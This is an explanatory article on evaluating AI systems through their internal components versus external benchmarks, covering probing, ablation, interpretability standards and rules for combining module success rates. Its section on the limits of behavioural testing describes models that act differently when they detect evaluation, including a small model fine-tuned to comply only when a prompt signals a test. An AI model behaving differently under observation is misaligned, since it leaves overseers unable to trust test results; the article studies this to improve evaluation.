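# Evaluating AI systems by their internal components

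## What counts as a component of an AI system?

Component-level evaluation means measuring the parts and internal quantities of an AI system, alongside its results on tasks, to explain or predict how well the whole system performs. Engineers routinely do this with machines they assemble from separate units. In much of current AI, the units are less obvious because training determines most of what happens inside the system.

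### Judging a system from outside

The usual way to assess an AI system is to give it tasks and score the results. The standard tool is the benchmark, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes as a curated set of questions and answers that yields an objective measure of performance. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a task and a metric, which together stand for a phenomenon that nobody can measure directly. Its example is GSM8K, a benchmark for language models (systems that produce text by predicting it one piece at a time). The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer only if it equals the reference answer. A score of 90 per cent means that nine in ten answers matched the reference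 answers. It takes a further inference to conclude that the model can reason, but AI researchers mostly report the score as if it were the capability, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*.

Bean and colleagues also had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that 81.3 per cent of the benchmarks used exact matching in their scoring. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a correct database query from a plain-language request. Of the articles, 53.4 per cent offered evidence that the benchmark measures the phenomenon it names.

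External evaluation means judging a system only by its outputs, on tasks or in use. Its forms include benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful or faulty outputs. In 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on two different forms. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* treats benchmarks as a common tool that cannot serve every purpose, and *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* describes how an organisation can assess a system's real-world impact and outcomes. An outside evaluator often has access only to an API, which lets one program send requests to another and receive replies. In its ARIA evaluations, NIST (2025) defines the "application" under test as a system it can access through an API.

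*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), states the idea formally. The model is a function f, and the evaluator picks a finite set D of inputs. The evidence consists of the pairs (x, f(x)) for each x in D and does not include how f gets from x to f(x).

### Modules

A component is any part or internal quantity of a system that someone can measure separately from the system's overall task score. The easiest components to recognise are modules, which engineers build as separate units.

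A device that translates spoken Spanish into spoken English can have three modules. A speech recogniser turns the sound into Spanish text, a translator turns the Spanish text into English text, and a speech synthesiser turns the English text into sound. Each module passes ordinary text to the next, so a tester can read, intercept or replace that text, and can test each module alone.

For the recogniser, the tester plays recordings with known transcripts and computes the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. One wrong word and one missing word in a twenty-word sentence make an error rate of 10 per cent. For the translator, bilingual judges can rate the English text, or a program can compare it with reference translations. For the synthesiser, listeners can write down what they hear. These figures measure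 the modules separately, whereas the device's end-to-end performance is how well the full system does its task from first input to final output. To measure that, the tester has to speak into the device and judge what comes out. Calculating it from the three module figures requires a combination rule, a formula or model that turns component figures into a figure for the whole.

A module's score depends on what the tester feeds into it. The translator may get clean text typed by a person, or the recogniser's output with its mistakes. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem with face recognition. A face-identification system can only identify faces that a face-detection system has already found. If the test images contain only those faces, the test will miss every failure that begins with the detector.

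A module can contain other modules. Barocas and colleagues describe a speech recogniser as having an acoustic model for the sounds of speech and a language model for the relations between words. Outsiders can sometimes work out which of the two is at fault without examining the system's internals. Koenecke and colleagues asked Black and white speakers to say the same sequences of words, tested five commercial recognisers, and found much higher word error rates for the Black speakers. Because the language models had the same word sequences to process for both groups, the researchers could be fairly sure that the acoustic models caused the difference.

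Some writers use "component" more broadly. In *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety*, Xia and Zhu (2024) separate component-level from system-level evaluation much as one would with the speech translator. They point out that a good object-recognition model for parking does not make a self-driving car safe, since the car must also manoeuvre precisely and avoid obstacles. But they also count training data as a component. Data shapes a system during training but is not a working part of the finished product, so checking its quality is neither an external evaluation nor a measurement of a component in the narrower sense.

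### Neural networks and whole-network figures

In a speech translator built today, each module would probably be a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, most of which are weights. The network computes in layers. In a simple layer, each unit (or neuron) multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is an activation, a number computed inside the network while it processes an input. Activations change with each input, while the weights of a finished network normally stay the same.

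Training sets a network's weights. The weights start at roughly random values. Training then runs the network on examples, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating these steps a very large number of times. This measure of error is called the training loss. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, and the training loss is the average over the text of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word (or fragment of a word) that came next. The loss at a single point is 0.69 if the model gave a probability of one half, 1.39 if it gave one quarter, and zero if it was certain.

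A whole-network figure is one number that describes a whole neural network or its training, such as training loss. Parameter count is another example, and anyone with the design can work it out. A common building block of language models expands a list of d numbers to a longer list of m numbers, then shrinks it back to d. The block uses two tables of d × m weights, plus m + d parameters that it adds to the sums. With d = 1,000 and m = 4,000, the block has 8,005,000 parameters, and adding up all the blocks gives the count for the network. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which developers can estimate from the design and the amount of data. Calculating a statistic of the weights, such as their average size in each layer, requires the file of weights but no test input.

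Training loss is a borderline case, since it comes from the network's outputs. It still differs from a benchmark score because nobody wants the next word of the training text predicted for its own sake, and because the loss depends on the exact probabilities, which users rarely see. Two models can give the same answers to every test question and have different losses.

### Mechanisms that nobody designed

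A single large language model that translates Spanish sentences into English is built differently from the speech translator. Its engineers chose the number of layers and the kinds of block in each, but training determined what the blocks do. As Barez and colleagues put it, people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. The design has no separate part for Spanish grammar or the dictionary, and no intermediate point where one part passes readable text to another.

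Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer contains two kinds of block. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptrons (the expanding and shrinking blocks above) transform the information at each position. Every block adds its output to a shared running total, the residual stream. Apart from some rescaling between layers, the network's state at any depth is the encoded input plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. Researchers can therefore remove one block's contribution and leave the rest in place.

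However, the natural parts of such a network may not match its blocks or its neurons. Barez and colleagues report that individual neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to people, so researchers also work with patterns spread over many neurons. They are looking for a mechanism, which is a set of internal computations, learned in training, that produces a particular behaviour. When they trace a mechanism's parts and the flow of information between them, they call the result a circuit.

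The best-known example is a mechanism for continuing repeated text. If a text runs A B C A B, the sensible guess for the next item is C, because C followed B the last time. Elhage and colleagues worked out in 2021 how a very small transformer, with two layers and only attention heads, makes this guess. A head in the earlier layer copies information about each item to the next position, so the position of C also contains the information that B came before it. When the network reaches the second B, a head in the later layer, called the induction head, uses this information to find that position and raises the probability of the item there, which is C. No engineer designed the two heads for this purpose. The mechanism is more complicated in larger models, though Barez and colleagues say that the core principle remains.

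Ablation is the main way to measure a mechanism. A researcher removes or disables a component and observes how the system's behaviour changes. In a neural network, this usually means overwriting the component's activations with uninformative values, such as zeros, averages, or the values from a run on an altered input. If the behaviour is scored, the component's effect is the intact network's score minus its score after the ablation. Barez and colleagues turn this into two ratios. A component's necessity is the share of the original score that is lost when the researcher ablates it, and its sufficiency is the share that remains when the researcher ablates everything else.

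Suppose a network completes 90 of 100 repeated sequences correctly, 18 after a circuit is ablated, and 63 when only the circuit is left working. Necessity is then 1 − 18/90 = 0.8, and sufficiency is 63/90 = 0.7. The researcher should also ablate random sets of the same number of components, because almost any damage may lower the score a little. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour.

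Researchers use probes to find out what information is present at some point in a network. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from the activations. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of cats. The researcher shows a network many pictures, records the activations, and trains a classifier to identify which activations came from pictures of cats. If the classifier does very well, information about cats appears to be strongly encoded there. Kenneth Li and colleagues used a similar method in 2023 to read the positions of the pieces from the activations of a network trained to play the board game Othello.

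Probing in its modern form is about a decade old. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) applied it to image-recognition networks. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reviewed its wide use on language, where the probe typically predicts a grammatical property of a text.

Probe accuracy needs a baseline, since a flexible enough classifier can find patterns in almost anything. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed training a second probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from that of the first. A probe with 95 per cent accuracy is less impressive if the second probe reaches 85 per cent. Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers can combine probing with ablation by erasing from the activations exactly the pattern that the probe relies on and observing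 whether the behaviour changes. If the behaviour stays the same, the network may still use the information, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

Probes and ablations both require white-box access, meaning permission and the means to inspect a model's weights and activations as well as its outputs. To run ablations, researchers must also be able to change the activations while the model runs.

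### Abilities and partial predictions

A system's abilities are distinct from its components, though the two are easily confused. Bean and colleagues found that 61.2 per cent of the benchmarks they reviewed define their phenomenon as a composite; the ability to act as an agent, for example, may consist of recognising what a user intends and producing output in a set format. A report on a system may therefore list separate scores for memory, reasoning and perception, much as *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profile of ten cognitive faculties. Such a profile resembles a list of parts, but if each score comes from a task, the profile is still an external evaluation. Two systems that give the same answer to every question would receive the same profile, even if one were a chain of modules and the other a single network. A memory score shows only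 that the system can return a fact it encountered earlier, while a component measurement could show whether the fact came from the network's weights or from a separate document retriever.

Component figures seldom fix the exact score of the full system, but they can still support a useful partial prediction, which gives a range, a bound or a ranking. If the synthesiser in the speech translator has no Welsh voice, the device cannot produce spoken Welsh, however good its translator is, which sets a bound on its performance. If two devices differ only in their recognisers, the one with the lower word error rate will probably translate better, which gives a ranking. Someone might use a language model's training loss to forecast a range, such as an examination score between 60 and 70 per cent, and the forecast would be wrong if the model scored 75. A range from 0 to 100 could never be wrong, but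 it would be useless. How precise a partial prediction must be depends on the decision. A buyer choosing between two devices may need only the ranking, whereas someone who has to guarantee a minimum standard needs a lower bound.

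## Why measure the inside if behaviour is what matters?

Measuring components takes time and access, and most people who use an AI system care only about what it does for them. In 2000, engineers at NIST called a workshop on measuring "intelligent systems", by which they mainly meant robots, vehicles and factory controllers that act with some independence. In *Performance Metrics for Intelligent Systems*, Evans and Messina asked the participants whether to measure only a system's external behaviour, or whether there was something to gain from measuring each piece separately. They gave the example of testing a robot's path-planning algorithm apart from its perception.

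Their reasons were practical. Sponsors could not judge whether research had met their requirements. Research teams kept rebuilding parts that already existed elsewhere because nobody could tell them which version was best. Nobody could predict how an approach would perform in a new application. A complete robot's score on one course helps little with these problems, since someone who needs a path planner wants to know how well it would work in a different robot. People can also credit the wrong part for a good score. Evans and Messina pointed out that a robot may cross a pile of rubble because of its mechanical build, whatever the quality of its software.

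### NIST's two vectors

The workshop's white paper, NIST's *Measuring Performance of Systems with Autonomy*, attempted a longer answer. Meystel drafted it, with additions from eighteen other researchers. He proposed two vectors (lists of numbers) for each system.

The vector of performance contains the outputs that the system's specification requires. The specification defines a region of acceptable values, and the tester measures the actual values and calculates the degree to which they belong to that region. Suppose a building's climate controller must hold the temperature between 20 and 22 degrees and the humidity between 40 and 50 per cent. A controller that holds 21.4 degrees and 52 per cent meets the first requirement and narrowly misses the second.

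The vector of intelligence contains properties that are supposed to explain performance. Meystel listed 25 possible coordinates, including how far back the system's memory reaches, how many objects it can store, the average number of links from each stored object to others, how far ahead it plans, how quickly it responds, and the smallest unit it can distinguish. The coordinates are not all internal, since a tester can time a response from outside, and some, such as the number of variables in the problem, describe the task more than the machine. Higher values are not always better. Meystel noted that too many links between stored objects can slow problem solving, so he added a coordinate for the ability to choose the right depth of association.

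He then asked the workshop two questions. Should testers measure the vector of intelligence in addition to the vector of performance, or instead of it? And if two systems have the same vector of performance, what does a difference in their vectors of intelligence imply, and could anyone express it in dollars? NIST left both questions open. One plausible answer to the second is that the difference is worth money only to a buyer who expects to use the system under conditions other than those tested.

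Meystel described a case in which the internal measure would mislead. A simple, even "obtuse", device can keep a room within a set range of temperatures very well. A cleverer device may do the job worse because it also adjusts the humidity, looks for patterns in the operator's recent commands and does other things the user does not need. Meystel thought simple devices suitable for closed systems, where a complete list of measurable requirements defines the problem. In an open system, the designer does not know all the variables in advance, and the machine has to learn many of its rules while it works. A tester working from outside can in principle check everything the user needs from a closed system, but the list of things to check for an open system is incomplete, so even a perfect vector of performance leaves some of the user's needs untested.

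The 2000 proposal also had no mathematical rule for combining the vectors of an intelligent system's subsystems, which form a hierarchy, into one vector for the whole system. Meystel considered it well understood how to compare one subsystem's vector with its target, but he admitted that the group "did not give too much thought yet" to integrating the vectors. He was optimistic because engineers had often managed it in practice. NIST later tested components and whole systems side by side in its SCORE framework.

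### Reeker's thesis

Larry Reeker's *Theoretical Constructs and Measurement of Performance and Intelligence in Intelligent Systems* (2001) made the strongest claim for internal measurement in this early work. Surface measurement compares the performance of one system with that of another. At deeper levels, researchers measure theoretical constructs, which are quantities that belong to a scientific theory, and Reeker contended that these measurements predict behaviour at the surface. Similarly, loading two beams until they break shows which is stronger, while measuring the stiffness of the steel lets an engineer calculate how far a beam of another length will bend.

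Reeker, Messina and Meystel developed the idea in NIST's *Measuring Performance and Intelligence of Intelligent Systems* (2001). They compared it with measuring human IQ. Psychologists lack a complete model of what produces IQ scores, but the scores are fairly consistent and somewhat useful for predicting behaviour. They thought researchers who study machines may have an advantage, because they can "get into the heads" of machines more readily than people's. One construct they suggested was a machine's ontology, its internal stock of concepts for the objects and actions in its world. An evaluator might compare two machines by how broad their ontologies are and how finely they distinguish things.

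They also used an analogy with building codes that Meystel had drawn in 2000. A code specifies the thickness of structural members, although its purpose is to keep the building from collapsing. The thickness is useful because engineers know how it relates to the weight a member can bear. Without that knowledge, an inspector could measure every beam precisely and still not know whether the building was safe. Reeker's thesis needs a similar theory for each construct. Such a theory was easier to imagine for machines whose engineers had written the world model by hand than it is for a neural network, where nobody has labelled the concepts. Evidence for the thesis therefore has to come from showing that particular internal measures predict particular results.

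### Equal scores from different mechanisms

Philosophers had already considered systems that perform equally well for different reasons. In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible typed conversation of a fixed length, such as an hour. The list is finite because a person can type only so much in an hour. Each time a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next sentence from it. It would converse sensibly for the whole hour just by searching a list. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, so two systems can behave alike even if only one is intelligent.

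Nobody could build this machine. With ten sensible choices at each of 100 turns, the list would need 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block needed the machine only to be logically possible, because he was asking what intelligence is. For predicting performance, the example supports a narrower conclusion, that a difference in mechanism matters only if it leads to different outputs on inputs that will come up in use. Knowing about the list doesn't improve a forecast of the first hour, because the machine is built to do well then, but it does help forecast the sixty-first minute, when the list runs out.

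Real systems sometimes resemble Block's machine on a small scale. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) argues that scores on test examples held out of training cannot reliably distinguish a model that has memorised answers from one that has learned a general method. One reason is that test questions leak into training text. For QNLI, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell if a sentence contains the answer to a question, earlier researchers had found contamination of over 50 per cent in popular collections of training text. The paper proposes examining the model's mechanism to check whether it uses a correct algorithm.

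A model can also take a shortcut without having seen the test. During the COVID-19 pandemic, developers trained models to diagnose the disease from chest X-rays. In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues found that models with leading benchmark results were often detecting features of particular hospitals, such as the presence of medical devices. *The Case for Model Science* (Biecek, Longo and colleagues, 2026) argues that known techniques for highlighting the parts of an image behind a prediction might have revealed this. Testing the models on X-rays from a hospital with different equipment might also have revealed it, without access to their internals.

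Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that two models may behave identically even though one relies on sound computation and the other on a brittle rule of thumb. Their main example is the English sentence "The doctor lost a stethoscope", which a model translates into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". The translation is valid, since Spanish requires a gender and the English gives none, so the model has to pick one. The model may produce this same output because it used the masculine as the ordinary default in Spanish, or because it picked up from its training data that doctors are men.

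Looking inside a model does not automatically show what it responds to. Lee and colleagues imagine training data in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A researcher finds a neuron that makes the output masculine. It may respond to doctors or to men, and no sentence like those in the training data can show which. The researcher has to try a sentence that contains only one of the two, such as one about a man with another job. But anyone who thinks of that sentence can also test the model from outside by reading its translation. The internal measurement saves effort mainly if it helps the researcher choose which sentences to try, or if it gives an answer from a single case when an external tester would need many.

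People can also wrongly assume that a model uses a faulty mechanism. In natural language inference, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. In 2018, researchers found that models could often label the pairs in popular datasets correctly after seeing only one of the two sentences. But Srikanth and Rudinger showed in 2022 that models trained on both sentences do not necessarily rely on this shortcut. The flaw in the datasets made scores hard to interpret, but it was not proof that any particular model exploited it.

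### What finite tests leave open

Better test questions can expose many shortcuts. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) asks whether such questions could ever expose all of them. The paper is about alignment, which is roughly whether a model acts on the aims and rules its developers intend, but the reasoning would hold for any hidden property that affects behaviour outside the tests.

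He illustrates it with an agent that has to cross a ten-by-ten grid containing squares of deadly lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in real use. One possible agent avoids lava everywhere. Another steers by the guardrails and gets lost without them. A third aims to take as few steps as possible, and it follows the safe path where guardrails are dense but cuts through the lava where they are not. All three cross safely when the guardrails are in place, so the results of the 1,000 tests don't show which agent is which.

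The formal version describes a model by a hypothesis θ, which fixes the probability π(a | h, z) that the model takes action a after an interaction history h, given a signal z that is correlated with being tested. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The evaluator sees behaviour only on a finite set of histories.
- The possible hypotheses include some whose behaviour depends on the signal z.
- At least two different hypotheses give the same behaviour on all the tested histories and different behaviour on some others.

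Given these assumptions, no behavioural test on those histories can identify which of the two hypotheses is true. The two hypotheses assign the same probability to every action in every tested history, and therefore to every record the evaluator could obtain. Any rule that turns records into verdicts will then return each verdict equally often under both, no matter how many times the evaluator repeats the tests.

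The conclusion depends mostly on the third assumption, from which it follows almost at once. It remains uncertain how often trained networks satisfy this assumption, and a theorem cannot settle that. Santos-Grueiro says that the result is conditional, not a universal impossibility, and that the problem depends on nothing else fixing the model's behaviour outside the tests. To show that such models can exist, he fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to comply when the prompt clearly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the same intent was only implicit. Because he trained the model to do this, the experiment does not show how common such behaviour is, though some models do recognise tests.

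He also derives a limit on how far behaviour can differ between testing and use. Let R be the setting (test or real use, each equally likely) and Z everything the model can observe. The mutual information I(Z; R) measures how much Z reveals about R. It is zero if the observations give no clue and ln 2, about 0.69, if they give the setting away completely. If V is the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any set of actions, then

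V ≤ √(2 · I(Z; R)).

With I(Z; R) = 0.02, V is at most 0.2, so an action that never occurs in testing could occur up to 20 per cent of the time in use. When I(Z; R) is above 0.5, the formula's limit on V is greater than 1 and rules nothing out. One way to lower the limit without internal access is to make the tests harder to distinguish from real use.

Internal measurement can in principle do better than behavioural testing, because the weights determine what a model does on every input, including those that nobody has tried. If two models behave differently on any input, their files must differ somewhere. Finding and understanding that difference is hard. Researchers have proposed using the internal workings of networks to distinguish robust alignment from a superficial rule that happens to work in testing, but Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that a given internal feature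 corresponds to robust alignment and not to such a rule. Recorded activations also cover only the inputs that researchers ran.

### Locating a fault

An external test can show that a system fails without showing where. If the speech translator from the previous section starts to mistranslate and its recogniser's word error rate has doubled, the maker can replace the recogniser and run the whole device again.

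Some neural networks allow a similar check because their designers built a readable stage into them. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of concepts that experts have chosen, then bases its answer on them. In 2020, Koh and colleagues applied this method to X-rays of arthritic knees, and performance improved significantly after experts corrected the concept predictions. However, Lee and colleagues point out that somebody has to define and label the concepts, which may not transfer to another task or even another dataset.

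For ordinary networks, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any one input. Ideally, each entry, or feature, corresponds to one concept, and a researcher could correct a fault by turning the right feature up or down. In practice, adjusting a feature often affects several behaviours at once, and the same adjustment may work on one input and fail on a similar one. Several features may also seem to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose between them. Lee and colleagues cite a feature for refusing requests that was found on text in chat format and failed to carry over to ordinary web text.

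They conclude that a claim about a model's internals must meet three standards before it can serve as an evaluation. It must be falsifiable, meaning that a targeted test could prove it wrong, or nobody can rely on it to repair a known fault. It must be reproducible, so that repeated runs and slightly altered inputs lead to the same mechanism, or an apparently faulty mechanism may be noise. And it must be predictive, which means that it states what the model will do under conditions that nobody has yet tested. They rate four families of methods against these standards:

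| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

"Attention" here means displays of which parts of the input a transformer's attention heads draw on. No method meets all three standards, and none gets a clear yes for prediction. Lee and colleagues rated the methods by judgement rather than by testing them all in one experiment. Such an experiment would be hard to run because there are no widely accepted benchmarks for all the methods. Barez and colleagues observe that researchers compare sparse autoencoders by how accurately they rebuild the activations and how few features they use, but compare methods for finding circuits by other measures, such as faithfulness to the model's behaviour.

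Concept bottleneck models have helped experts correct errors, but Lee and colleagues do not consider them predictive. Locating a fault and forecasting how well the whole system will perform are different tasks, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

### The case for testing from outside

People can benefit from something nobody understands. Biecek and colleagues mention that doctors used aspirin for over seven decades before anyone discovered how it worked. Systems with different internals can also serve users equally well. Two programs may sort a list of names by different procedures and always return the same list, and a user who is satisfied with the speed of both has no reason to prefer either.

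External testing also has a firm statistical basis. If a system completes 950 of 1,000 tasks drawn at random from those it will meet in use, its true success rate is very probably between about 93.6 and 96.4 per cent. Testing four times as many tasks would halve the width of that range. The calculation holds however the system works internally, provided future tasks come from the same source and the system treats them the same way. No internal measure of a neural network yet has a comparably simple guarantee.

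Rare failures are harder to measure with external tests. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the tester can be about 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. Showing that a system fails less than once in a thousand times therefore takes 3,000 tests without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in a million takes three million. Running 3,000 tests may well cost less than studying the internals, but three million may be unaffordable, particularly if a person has to judge each result.

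Biecek and colleagues discuss the objection that enough testing and monitoring could make an AI system safe without anyone understanding how it works. They reply that testers can only cover conditions they anticipate, while the most serious failures tend to occur in novel situations, and that behaviour alone cannot distinguish a genuinely aligned model from one that has learned to recognise tests. Both points are fair, but they show only that external tests are incomplete, not that current internal methods can fill the gap. Biecek and colleagues themselves report that different techniques for explaining image classifiers often give contradictory explanations of the same model, and that checking an explanation requires knowing what the model really relies on, which researchers don't know. Meanwhile, external testing has uncovered faults that developers had missed. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues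 found that about 1 per cent of transcriptions by Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, contained invented phrases or whole sentences, which can be detected by comparing the transcript with the recording.

The cognitive framework of Burnell and colleagues profiles a system across ten faculties. It covers what the system can accomplish, not how, so that it can apply to any design. Burnell and colleagues also recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools and modules. They expect testing the core model alone to become less practical, because companies often do not disclose how their systems work and the parts may be hard to separate. They also expect it to become less informative, because a model without its tools and instructions does not perform as it would in use.

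They acknowledge that testing the whole system has drawbacks. The same model seems more intelligent with better software around it, much as a person might with a calculator. A memory test may measure only the system's ability to search the internet, so anyone who wants to know which part produced the result has to separate the parts again, at least by switching off the search tool. Whole-system testing is better for deciding whether to use a particular product, but it is a poor guide to what will happen when the product's maker replaces one part.

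Burnell and colleagues call end-to-end tests of important workflows "absolutely critical" before deployment. They do not claim that their profile of faculties predicts performance in use, and they say that researchers still need to demonstrate how each faculty relates to real-world tasks. Like a profile of faculties, a measurement of internals needs evidence that connects it to the results people want.

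### Predictions that use only external results

A benchmark average is a crude forecast because it assigns the same chance of success to easy and hard tasks. Several methods make better use of external results, and internal measures should be judged against them.

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for examinations, estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker from a table of right and wrong answers. Burnell and colleagues suggest it as a way to score AI systems. In a common version, a system with ability c answers a question of difficulty d correctly with probability

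P = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(c − d))),

where k determines how sharply the probability falls as questions get harder. With k = 1 and an ability of 1, the system has a 73 per cent chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 12 per cent chance on one of difficulty 3. The average on an old test can then become a forecast for a new test with a different mixture of questions.

Demand-and-capability models extend this to several dimensions. Evaluators rate what each task demands, for example in reasoning, specialist knowledge and attention, and estimate the highest level of each demand that the system can usually handle. If the system can handle level 4 in reasoning but only level 2 in chemistry, it will probably fail a task that requires level 3 in both. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) applied 18 such scales to 15 language models. Predictions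 of success on individual questions were more accurate with these scales than with statistical models that worked directly from the question text, especially on unfamiliar tasks.

An assessor is a separate model that learns to predict another system's results. Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed proposed the idea in 2022. The developer collects the system's scores on past tasks and trains the assessor to estimate each score from a description of the task. If the system has often failed at multiplying long numbers, the assessor will give it a low chance of success on the next long multiplication, although it has no information about why the system fails. But the patterns it learns from past tasks may not hold for an out-of-distribution input, which differs in kind from those used in training or testing.

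### Added predictive value

These methods provide a test for any internal measure. Its added predictive value is how much it improves a prediction already based on external tests. To estimate it, a researcher builds one predictor from external results alone and a second from the same results plus the internal measure. Both then make predictions for systems or inputs that played no part in building them. If L is the average error,

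added predictive value = L(external) − L(external + internal).

Suppose the external predictor misses the true scores of new models by 6 percentage points on average. If the combined predictor misses them by 4, the internal measure has reduced the average error by 2 points, but if the combined predictor also misses by 6, the internal measure has not improved accuracy.

An internal measure can correlate with performance without adding anything to an external test. Suppose that, across many models, an external test has a correlation of 0.8 with performance in use, and an internal measure has a correlation of 0.7. The external test alone accounts for 64 per cent of the variation in performance (0.8 squared). If the two measures have a correlation of 0.875 with each other, a linear prediction from both still accounts for 64 per cent, so the internal measure adds nothing. If their correlation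 with each other is 0.4, the two together account for about 81 per cent, which makes the internal measure worth having.

The comparison must also be fair to the external predictor. *Pando* (2026) identifies two ways studies of internal methods can go wrong. They may reward a plausible account of the model that does not improve predictions of its behaviour, or credit the internal method with information that an evaluator could have obtained by asking the model. In experiments where auditors try to uncover a model's hidden information, strong methods that use only its inputs and outputs can outperform the rest. *Pando* therefore tests models that follow a hidden decision rule and varies whether they were trained to explain themselves, in order to separate what a model will reveal when asked from what only its internals contain.

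The comparison should also account for the time and money each method takes. If a study of a model's internals takes two weeks, its predictions should be compared with those the same people could make after two more weeks of external testing. With thousands of recent results on tasks just like those to come, external predictions already have little error. An internal measure can improve on them more when tests are few or expensive, when failures are rare but serious, or when the system will meet inputs unlike any in its tests.

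## How can component figures be combined into a prediction for the whole?

A tester calculating a figure for the whole system from figures for its parts also has to know how the parts work together. The NIST group of 2000 left that question open. The rule for combining the figures depends on whether the system needs all its parts to succeed or only one, and on whether the parts tend to fail on the same inputs.

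### Parts in series

In the speech translator, each module works on the output of the one before. Suppose a tester collects many Spanish sentences and marks each module right or wrong on each sentence. The recogniser succeeds on 95 per cent, the translator on 90 per cent when it gets a correct transcript, and the synthesiser on 90 per cent when it gets a correct translation. If the device succeeds only when all three modules do, and they fail independently of one another, its success rate is the product of theirs:

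P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ = 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.77.

Out of 1,000 sentences, 950 get a correct transcript, 855 of those get a correct translation, and the synthesiser speaks about 770 of those clearly.

All three figures have to be in the same unit, which here is success on a whole sentence. The recogniser's word error rate is unsuitable because it doesn't determine how many sentences are transcribed correctly. At a rate of 5 per cent, sentences of twenty words contain one error each on average. Every transcript has a mistake if the errors are spread evenly, but 95 per cent of the transcripts could be perfect if the errors all fall in a few very noisy recordings.

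Independence means that a failure by one module on a sentence gives no clue about whether another module will fail on it. That is often untrue. A long sentence full of unusual names may defeat both the recogniser and the translator. A version of the product rule that needs no such assumption is

P = P(R) × P(T | R) × P(S | R and T),

where R, T and S stand for success by the recogniser, translator and synthesiser, and the bar means "given". The formula is always correct for a system that needs all three successes, but the tester has to measure the translator on the sentences that the recogniser got right, and the synthesiser on those that both earlier modules got right. Rates from three separate laboratories, each with its own test sentences, don't supply these figures.

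### What the rates guarantee without independence

If the tester knows the three success rates on the same set of sentences, measured with correct input to each module, but doesn't know which sentences each module failed on, the rates still limit how well the device can perform.

The device cannot succeed on more sentences than its least successful module does, so its success rate is at most 0.90. It reaches this limit if, out of 100 sentences, the translator and the synthesiser fail on the same ten and the recogniser's five failures are among those ten.

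The lower limit comes from adding up the modules' failures. Out of 100 sentences, the recogniser fails on five, the translator on ten and the synthesiser on ten. The device fails only where at least one module fails, so it fails on at most 5 + 10 + 10 = 25 sentences and succeeds on at least 75. It succeeds on exactly 75 only if no two modules fail on the same sentence.

For any number of parts in series, the same reasoning gives

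max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ)) ≤ P ≤ min pᵢ,

where Σ(1 − pᵢ) is the sum of the failure rates. Since the device can reach either end of the range from 0.75 to 0.90, nobody can narrow it without measuring something else.

The range is a partial prediction, but it is enough for some decisions. Without testing the whole device, a buyer who needs it to work at least 70 per cent of the time can accept it, and a buyer who needs 95 per cent can reject it. A buyer who needs 80 per cent can't decide yet. The range widens quickly as parts are added. If five parts each work 90 per cent of the time, the whole device's success rate could be anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent, and with ten such parts the lower limit is zero.

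### When a later part corrects an earlier one

So far, one wrong transcript has meant a failed translation. But a translator may still produce the right English sentence when the recogniser has dropped an article or misspelt a verb. Suppose it succeeds on 40 per cent of faulty transcripts and still on 90 per cent of correct ones. The success rate of the first two stages is then

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.855 + 0.020 = 0.875.

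If the synthesiser succeeds on 90 per cent of these correct translations, the device's success rate is 0.875 × 0.90 = 0.7875, or about 0.79. The translator has compensated for some of the recogniser's mistakes, which the simple product rule does not account for.

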